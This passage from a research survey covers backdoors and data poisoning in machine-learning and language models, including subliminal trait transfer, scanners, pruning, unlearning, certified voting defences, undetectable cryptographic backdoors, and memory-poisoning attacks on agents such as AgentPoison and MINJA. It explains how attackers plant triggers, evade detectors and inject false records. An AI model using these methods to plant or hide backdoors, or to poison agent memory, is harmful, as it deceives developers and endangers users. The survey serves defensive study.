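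Egan and colleagues designed a defence for developers who have only one teacher model. The developer fine-tunes copies of a model on several of the teacher's datasets and looks for a weight change that is nearly the same in every copy. Skills vary with the task, so a change that appears in every copy may reflect a hidden trait. The developer can then amplify that change to identify the trait, or remove it. Egan and colleagues tested the defence on animal preferences, using a student and teacher that shared a starting model.

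### How the trait is carried

The number-sequence experiments have a partial explanation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the signal to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Ignoring those positions in training removed most of the effect.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how those tokens could carry a preference. An instruction to love cats was found to shift the model's internal activity in roughly one direction, even when the model is writing numbers. A student model that learns to imitate the numbers learns the same shift, which makes it favour cats too. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the effect. The shift alters the numbers in a way that is specific to each model, which would explain why the trait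 rarely passes to a different model.

That explanation doesn't account for Phantom Transfer, which works between unrelated models. Its researchers tried to reproduce the attack by adding such a shift directly to the teacher. The teacher's text then openly praised the target, but students trained on it named the target or something closely related in at most 26% of answers.

They suggest that different models learn similar associations from their pretraining text, and that the teacher's choice of words draws on these. Some of the answers the informed judge flagged fit this idea. For example, when asked for two examples of a liquid, the teacher that favoured the United Kingdom answered tea and rain. The greater effect of open-ended requests also fits, since they give the teacher more choice of words. But removing the flagged answers barely weakened the attack, and nobody has identified which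 features of the remaining answers carry the preference.

It is also unclear exactly what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that if the teacher loves owls, the student may have learned to like owls or just to think of them. In Phantom Transfer, students rarely named Catholicism, Reagan or the United Kingdom as their least favourite, which suggests a real preference. But that preference can be broad, as with OLMo-2, which named Catholicism in 42% of answers and Catholicism or another form of Christianity in 92%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) also reports that students sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

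A student model can even pick up a trait from another model without reading anything that model wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, which a judge model with a hidden trait had scored, and still acquired the trait. The scores carried the trait, so a filter that inspects only the text would have missed it.

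## Finding and removing backdoors

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data or in the finished model, but only whoever trains the model can search the data. A company that downloads someone else's model usually has just the weights and doesn't know the trigger or its effect.

### Searching the training data

*Spectral signatures* are traces that poisoned examples leave in a network's features. A trigger has to override everything else in an example, so a network that learns the backdoor represents the trigger strongly. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that this strong representation makes the features of poisoned examples more similar to each other than to those of clean examples with the same label.

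To find them, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the defender subtracts the average features h̄ from the features h_j of each example and finds the direction v in which the results vary most. Each example's score depends on how far it lies along that direction:

score_j = ((h_j − h̄) · v)²

The defender then deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 training images per label. A network trained with 250 poisoned images in the dataset misclassified over 90% of images that carried the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate on such images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

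The method fails when the poisoned examples are too few or too similar to the clean ones. If they make up a share ε of a label's examples and their average features lie a distance d from the clean average, they add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the clean examples vary little along that line, the added variance must exceed their largest natural variance in any direction. With 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples, d must be at least 4.7 times the largest natural standard deviation. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it must be about 32 times.

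In 2018, Chen and colleagues proposed a related method, *activation clustering*, which splits the features for each label into two clusters and treats a small, distinct cluster as suspicious. It also depends on a gap between poisoned and clean examples, and a class that naturally contains two kinds of image can cause a false alarm.

An attacker can make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers ran the spectral method on the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and set it to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, although a random choice would have caught about 15. The method looks for outliers along the direction in which the images' representations vary most, and that direction must have reflected some natural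 difference between the images.

Both methods are harder to apply to language models because pretraining text has no labels to group examples by. Statistical filters of this kind failed to stop the attack in *Phantom Transfer*.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches a finished image classifier for a trigger. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier f assign any image x to that class:

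minimise over m and p: Σ loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

The mask m sets where the patch goes, p is its pattern, and λ controls how heavily the search penalises large patches. Making the network assign every image to a given class normally takes a large patch. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, the network probably has a backdoor. The defender needs the network and some clean images, but no poisoned ones.

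This search is much harder in a language model because there is no short list of classes to try, and we can't change a word in small steps as we can a pixel. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed response tends to complete it when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether any token leads to the same highly probable response every time.

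BAIT came out of TrojAI, a US government research programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, reports that BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

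Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search for the trigger by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner needs only the model's files, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with nothing after it, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
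2. It finds strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tests the ten best candidates, and flags the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

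The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The table compares the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on four groups of models that repeat a fixed sentence. ICLScan requires knowledge of the planted behaviour.

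| Model | Backdoored versions | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a false alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The false alarm rate matters for a public model library, where most models are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 11 false alarms for every real detection.

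The scanner is also less general than its short list of requirements suggests. It can search without knowing the planted behaviour, but its last step used one score designed for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that slants political answers would need a third score. The first step depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of this memorisation when they checked a backdoor they had trained themselves.

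Triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, are harder to reconstruct. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that look for them by analysing the model's internal activity. These methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A backdoored model processes a prompt differently when the trigger is present, and a simple classifier can often detect the change. In TrojAI's version, the defender records the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text) for two sets of prompts, and subtracts one average from the other:

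w = average(h when the backdoor is active) − average(h when it is not)

For a new prompt with activations h, a high value of w · h suggests that the backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues tested this on backdoors in 40 language models. The best classifier for each backdoor distinguished active from inactive cases with an average AUC of 0.935, and the signal was usually present by the fourth of 32 layers. The average was 0.998 when the training data had the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after it.

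To train these classifiers, the researchers needed prompts that contained the trigger, and a defender who had those would already know about the backdoor. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues avoided this by training on general pairs of contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger. Such a classifier could monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when someone activates a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that finding the backdoor beforehand still requires prompts that activate it.

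Haselhorst and colleagues' own method needs neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. It takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then compares the two models on other prompts, adding up the differences over all layers:

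s(x) = Σ_l |h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x)|

The method is useful because it also gives high scores to prompts that are merely related to the trigger. One test model had learned to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts expressed no obsession. A human auditor could investigate from there. The ranking doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, since some group ranks first for every model.

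An attacker can also train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. But in one of their tests, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An attacker who needs only occasional success might accept that success rate. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they expect the detection method to be little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts.

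### Questioning the model

An auditor can also question a model about its habits and loyalties, although this did not reveal the backdoor in *Phantom Transfer*. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to work out and state any trigger it has. The auditor can then check the answer by putting the suspected trigger in a prompt. If the model names no trigger, it may have no backdoor, or it may have failed to describe one.

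### What TrojAI tested

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced TrojAI in 2019. The programme gave research teams mixed sets of clean and backdoored models, then tested their detectors on other models the teams could not see. It began with image classifiers and later added text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models.

Two approaches dominated: weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had similar models for comparison, but became much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction took more computing and was arguably the most successful approach. In 11 of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues report its results, its best AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96. In its worst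 round, which used models that classify network traffic, its best AUC was 0.71.

In the April 2024 language model round, detectors from several teams reached an AUC of 1.00. Yet Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The round was much easier than the general problem because the models had only about 7 billion parameters, their triggers and planted responses were fixed phrases, and each backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time to be included.

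Reese and colleagues took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05, so it is unclear how general the problem is.

Detectors kept raising false alarms throughout the programme. Clean models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but this does not show that anyone tampered with it. The detectors were also sensitive to how the models had been trained, and a method built for one kind of model often failed on another.

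### Clean training and pruning

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data, but backdoors often survive ordinary post-training. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it not to respond that way. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well on the prompts used to test them but still responded to the real trigger.

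A more drastic method from TrojAI, called selective amnesia, trains a classifier on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. The defender then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. Reese and colleagues consider this promising for classifiers, but a language model has far more to relearn.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, relies on the observation that backdoors often use different neurons than ordinary inputs do. The defender removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, then trains the network further to restore the accuracy lost to pruning.

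TrojAI measured removal with a score that combines the fall in attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy the model keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

In the round on traffic sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. After pruning, the attacks still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 71% for backdoored models and 51% for clean ones. Pruning every suspicious model as a precaution would therefore do a lot of harm. A system that corrected the model's activations while the model ran did much better. Attacks worked 7% of the time, and accuracy was at least 96%. But the system had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and a defender facing a new kind of attack would not have such a collection.

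Finding the right parts to remove is also difficult, because the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the model's response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch.

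### Unlearning poisoned examples

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Retraining from scratch without those examples does this exactly, but it takes too much compute to be practical for many large models. Most unlearning methods approximate the result with less compute.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, more than a real defender could expect to have. No method undid all the types of poisoning they tried, even with a fairly large computing budget, and the results varied with the task.

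They also devised a test for traces that don't visibly affect behaviour. They added random noise ξ to some training examples and later checked whether the model still reflected that particular noise:

I = (g · ξ) / (σ|g|)

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original input, and σ is the size of the noise. If unlearning has worked, I averages zero over the poisoned examples, as it would for noise the model had never seen. A clearly positive average means the poisoned examples still influence the model.

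*MUBox* (2025) also reports mixed results, with success varying greatly by the type of poisoning and the setting. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

A defender will probably find only some of the poison. Even full retraining without the examples they found can then fail, because the remaining ones plant the backdoor again. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*'s experiments, retraining did not remove the effects of manipulating 1% of the training data, even when the defender knew 80% of the manipulated examples. The same could happen in pretraining, where about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents and the developer found 80% of them, 250 would remain.

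Some approximate methods do better here than retraining. One, called selective synaptic dampening, weakens the weights that matter most for the known poisoned examples. It removed a simple *BadNets* backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, presumably because every poisoned example taught the same association. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

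Unlearning can even activate an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who submits poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect. The attacker later asks the developer to delete the cancelling examples, as privacy laws may allow, and the poison takes effect once the model unlearns them.

### Why a failed search doesn't show that a model is clean

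Suppose one in ten of the models a company is considering has a backdoor. If a scanner detects 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a model that passes still has a 1.3% chance of having one. This figure holds only if the backdoors resemble those used to measure the 88%. If the scanner can't detect a certain kind at all, passing the scan is no evidence that a model is free of that kind.

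Defenders have to rule out many kinds of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is split across a conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model. A scanner that tries short strings in single prompts would probably miss both. In theory, an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

Results on test backdoors may also be too optimistic. Researchers usually plant simple triggers that work nearly every time, because they need to know whether a detector is right. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors they trained themselves may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally or are deliberately hidden by an attacker. An attacker can run published scanners before releasing a model and keep adjusting the backdoor until it passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues note, for example, that extra training could make a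 backdoor ignore near-matches of its trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

TrojAI avoided part of this problem by keeping its test models secret from the teams that built the detectors. A more realistic test would also give the people planting the backdoors copies of the detectors and reward them for evading detection.

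## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

A certified defence, unlike a scanner, comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given output, whatever form the poison takes. Such defences usually reduce the model's accuracy and require more computing.

### Voting across separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presented a certified defence against attackers who can add or remove any training examples. The method splits the training data into k parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding one example can't move any of the others.

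One added example therefore affects one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of changes the vote is certain to withstand is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. For a vote of 150 to 60, 45 poisoned examples could at worst produce a tie at 105, so r is 45 when t is 0 and 44 when t is 1. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another that may belong to a different part.

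The proof holds even when the training data already contains poisoned examples. If there are at most r of them, training without them would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on 60,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The last column shows how many added or removed examples the vote could withstand and still classify at least half the test images correctly.

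| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Using more models raises the highest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k models, but each model has less data to learn from and the models' votes are more divided. The trade-off is much milder if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then use features learned from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, a version that does this was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels.

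The numbers are much worse for pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in experiments. Withstanding 250 added documents requires a gap of 500 votes between the top two answers, so the developer needs at least 500 models, and with exactly 500 they must all agree. If the training text of the largest model in those experiments were split 500 ways, each part would have 520 million tokens. At the same ratio of data to size, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters. Every answer would also mean running all 500 models.

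### Finite aggregation

The basic certificate assumes that every poisoned example switches one vote from the winner to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains stronger certificates by training several models on each example. The method splits the data into k × d parts and uses each part to train d of the k × d models. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data on average, so its accuracy stays about the same.

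A poisoned example in part j can now affect d models, but some of them may already vote for the runner-up. The most it can narrow the gap, measured as a share of all votes, is

loss_j = (1 + w_j − u_j)/k

Here w_j and u_j are the shares of those d models that vote for the winner and the runner-up. If three of four models vote for the winner and one for the runner-up, the loss is 1.5/k, compared with 2/k in the basic certificate. The attacker will pick the most damaging parts, so the certificate for m changes adds up the m largest losses.

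The gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, the share of test images that the method classified correctly with a certificate covering up to ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this took 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gain on any of the three datasets was 4.77 percentage points.

### How much poison any learner can tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), by the same three researchers, proposes that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get a particular answer right, no defence of any kind can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If n is 500, for instance, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate roughly 100 poisoned examples. The conjecture gives this limit only up to a constant factor.

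The reasoning uses two possible versions of the truth whose data differ in a share δ of examples. To tell them apart, a learner needs n clean examples, where n is at least about 1/δ. In a training set of N examples, an attacker can make one version look exactly like the other by changing about δN of them. If the learner needs only this minimum, n is about 1/δ, so the attacker has to change about N/n examples.

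Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified classification problems. In one, the m possible inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each answer separately. That takes about m examples, so the limit is about N/m, roughly the number of times each input appears in the data. For the same reason, an isolated fact that few documents mention would be easy to poison.

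If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible. Better defences would then have to come from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on more varied versions of their images. At similar accuracy, the amount of poison the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a dataset of German traffic signs.

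The conjecture concerns an attacker who uses the whole poisoning budget against one input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overestimate the power of attacks on overall accuracy, because the same poison may not affect many inputs at once.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token therefore guarantees nothing if poisoning could have changed the third. There is also no short list of possible answers, and many answers are equally good.

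In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish two guarantees. Stability means poison can't change the model's output at all. Validity means poison can't make the model produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, though it may change the wording in harmless ways.

Validity is easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for A, 30 for B and 10 for the harmful token C. Moving 15 votes from A to B ties them at 45, so stability holds for at most 15 changes. To make C win, the attacker has to move votes from A to C. Moving 25 ties them at 35, so validity holds for 25 changes if ties don't favour C.

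Ghitu and Wicker tested this on an agent choosing among 150 tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. Without poison, the copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

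Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, up from 0.3 seconds. Running them all at once, with enough hardware, would remove the delay. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Guarantees for longer text were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained three small language models on it. The basic vote guaranteed the exact wording of about the first six tokens against one changed example, but less than one token on average against nine. The guarantee of validity covered 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and 8 or 9 tokens against nine.

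The proofs assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a whole model, so voting often works better in practice than the certificate guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of tests on a single model, but in less than 6% when 20 models voted.

### Voting on retrieved passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies the same idea to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages retrieved for each question. Its defence, RobustRAG, divides these passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. If ten passages are each treated as a group, two corrupted passages leave eight answers unaffected.

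Counting votes is not enough to combine the answers, because correct answers can differ in wording. For example, "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" both name the highest mountain. Ghitu and Wicker describe two methods that RobustRAG uses. One collects keywords that appear in many of the separate answers and asks the model to write a final answer from them. The other combines next-token probabilities and uses the result only when the leading token is far enough ahead.

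The certificate limits the damage from a small number of corrupted passages among those retrieved for one question. It offers no protection if the attacker's passages fill most of the groups. Answering from each group separately could also fail on questions that require facts from two passages.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Proofs can also favour the attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details.

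Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. When part of an application is a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the normal decision. Without the key, nobody can find, in any practical amount of time, an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee holds if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption.

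The bank might still notice the signature check by examining the model's internals. The second construction prevents this, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights that are never trained. The company trains the network honestly on the bank's data, but replaces the random weights with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then reverses the decision. Distinguishing these weights from random ones would require solving a problem at least as hard as those behind encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

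The second proof doesn't cover language models, in which training changes every layer. The attacker also has to control the random numbers used in training, which someone who plants web pages cannot do. Whether this backdoor would survive further training is an open question. Anyone who compares a triggered input with the original can also copy the key, whereas with the signature-based backdoor, seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone forge new ones.

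In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. For such a backdoor to work, the model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, the attacker's models detected it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than guessing.

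The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which are hard to get before an attack. Kaneko obtained some by applying an existing trigger-reconstruction method to the backdoored model. This worked well for triggers that combined up to eight strings but usually failed at ten. The proof also doesn't apply to attackers who edit weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models.

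### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (as on a clock with n hours) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results, so that u cancels out. The chance of an error in any of the three steps is at most 45%. The defender can therefore get the right answer with high probability, without finding out which inputs are corrupted, by repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result.

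Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to tasks whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and to some yes-or-no tasks, including those a shallow decision tree can solve. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights or assume anything about its backdoor. But the proof requires the task to have the right mathematical structure, and they offer no equivalent method for open-ended text.

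Randomized smoothing, a more familiar technique, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. It can fail against a backdoor because the attacker can also corrupt all the nearby inputs without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy. The new method avoids this by querying the model on random inputs spread across the whole range of ordinary data.

### Guarantees still missing for text and agents

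Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect every vote. Each certificate also applies to one exact prompt, so the same prompt with a trigger added needs its own certificate. A validity certificate rules out the specific harmful text the developer lists, but not a paraphrase or a general political slant.

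Certificates that cover a limited number of poisoned examples are poorly suited to an attacker who supplies an entire dataset. Narang and colleagues designed their voting method for that situation, but they support it with experiments instead of a certificate. A developer could adapt partition voting by keeping each supplier's data in a single part. The certificate would then cover a limited number of dishonest suppliers, but it would be useful only with many independent suppliers of similar data.

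The tool-calling certificate for agents covers a single choice. An attacker may control the result of that tool call, which becomes part of the next prompt. A guarantee for a whole task would have to limit both the poison in the training data and the hostile text the agent reads.

Guarantees are even harder to obtain for long-term memory. Lin and colleagues point out that defences against corrupted retrieval mostly work within a single session or retrieval. RobustRAG's proof requires a limit on how many retrieved passages are corrupt, but an agent may turn one poisoned entry into several summaries that repeat the same falsehood. Splitting the retrieved notes into groups also doesn't help if the agent has only one note about a supplier's bank details and an attacker planted it, because there are no correct notes to outvote it.

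## How attackers get text into an agent's memory

An attacker who can edit an agent's memory store can plant a false record directly. Most attackers can't do that, so they have to get the agent to write the record. The first research studied direct planting, the easier case, in attacks on the document collections that language models search for answers.

### Poisoned document collections

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who can add a few texts to a collection but can't read it or query the language model. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the head of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook".

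A planted text works only if the search software selects it for that question and the language model gives the false answer after reading it. The software turns the question and every text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and returns the texts closest to the question. Zou and colleagues wrote each planted text in two parts, one to get it selected and one to produce the false answer.

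In one test, researchers planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the model gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions. A large collection offers little protection because planted texts only have to match the question more closely than the few clean texts nearest to it. But *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

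### Writing records to the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to agents that look up records of earlier tasks and imitate them. The attacker can add records to the store, but the attack also requires the victim's later request to contain a trigger. The researchers optimised the trigger so that any request containing it has an embedding close to those of the planted records and far from all others. Requests without the trigger rarely retrieve the planted records.

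Chen and colleagues planted 20 records in a driving agent's memory of 23,000, 4 in a question-answering agent's store of 10,000 passages, and 2 in a hospital agent's memory of about 700. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the first two stores and about 0.3% of the third. The hospital agent normally starts with four records, but Chen and colleagues added the rest because almost every attack they tried succeeded against such a small memory.

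The average success rate of over 80% in the paper's abstract matches only the retrieval results. In 81.2% of tests, every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. The intended harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests, and the planted records may not have caused all of those failures. In one set of tests of a weaker attack on the hospital agent, the harmful outcome occurred 45.8% of the time, although every retrieved record was poisoned only 9.4% of the time. Some of the harm may have come from retrieving a single poisoned record, or from the agent's own mistakes.

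### Sending only queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no access to the agent's memory store. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker might aim to make the agent look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A.

The agent saves past requests with its reasoning. The attacker adds a passage to a request that leads the agent to connect A with B, then repeats the request, shortening the passage each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records and copies the faulty reasoning. Eventually it saves an ordinary-looking request with that reasoning attached, and it is likely to retrieve this record when the victim asks something similar.

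On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced a poisoned record, and the agent repeated the faulty reasoning for 76.8% of the victim's requests. On one set of hospital data, the two rates were 95.6% and 57.0%. However, the memories started with only four records or none, and Dong and colleagues mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. When they raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the hospital data but stayed above 80% on the two other datasets they tried.

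Correct records about the victim make the attack harder. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack with just six such records already in memory. When the agent retrieved ten records per request, the attack succeeded at most 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with a small Llama model, although nearly all the malicious records got into memory. When the agent retrieved three, those rates fell to 6% and 0%.

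Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o screen requests. With a prompt written for this attack, it flagged 131 of 135 malicious requests on the hospital data but none on a shopping agent. With a general prompt, it flagged 53 of 135 malicious requests on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the hospital data.

MINJA takes a series of requests, unlike the single-interaction attack in *InjecMEM* (2026).

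### Four ways an agent writes to its own memory

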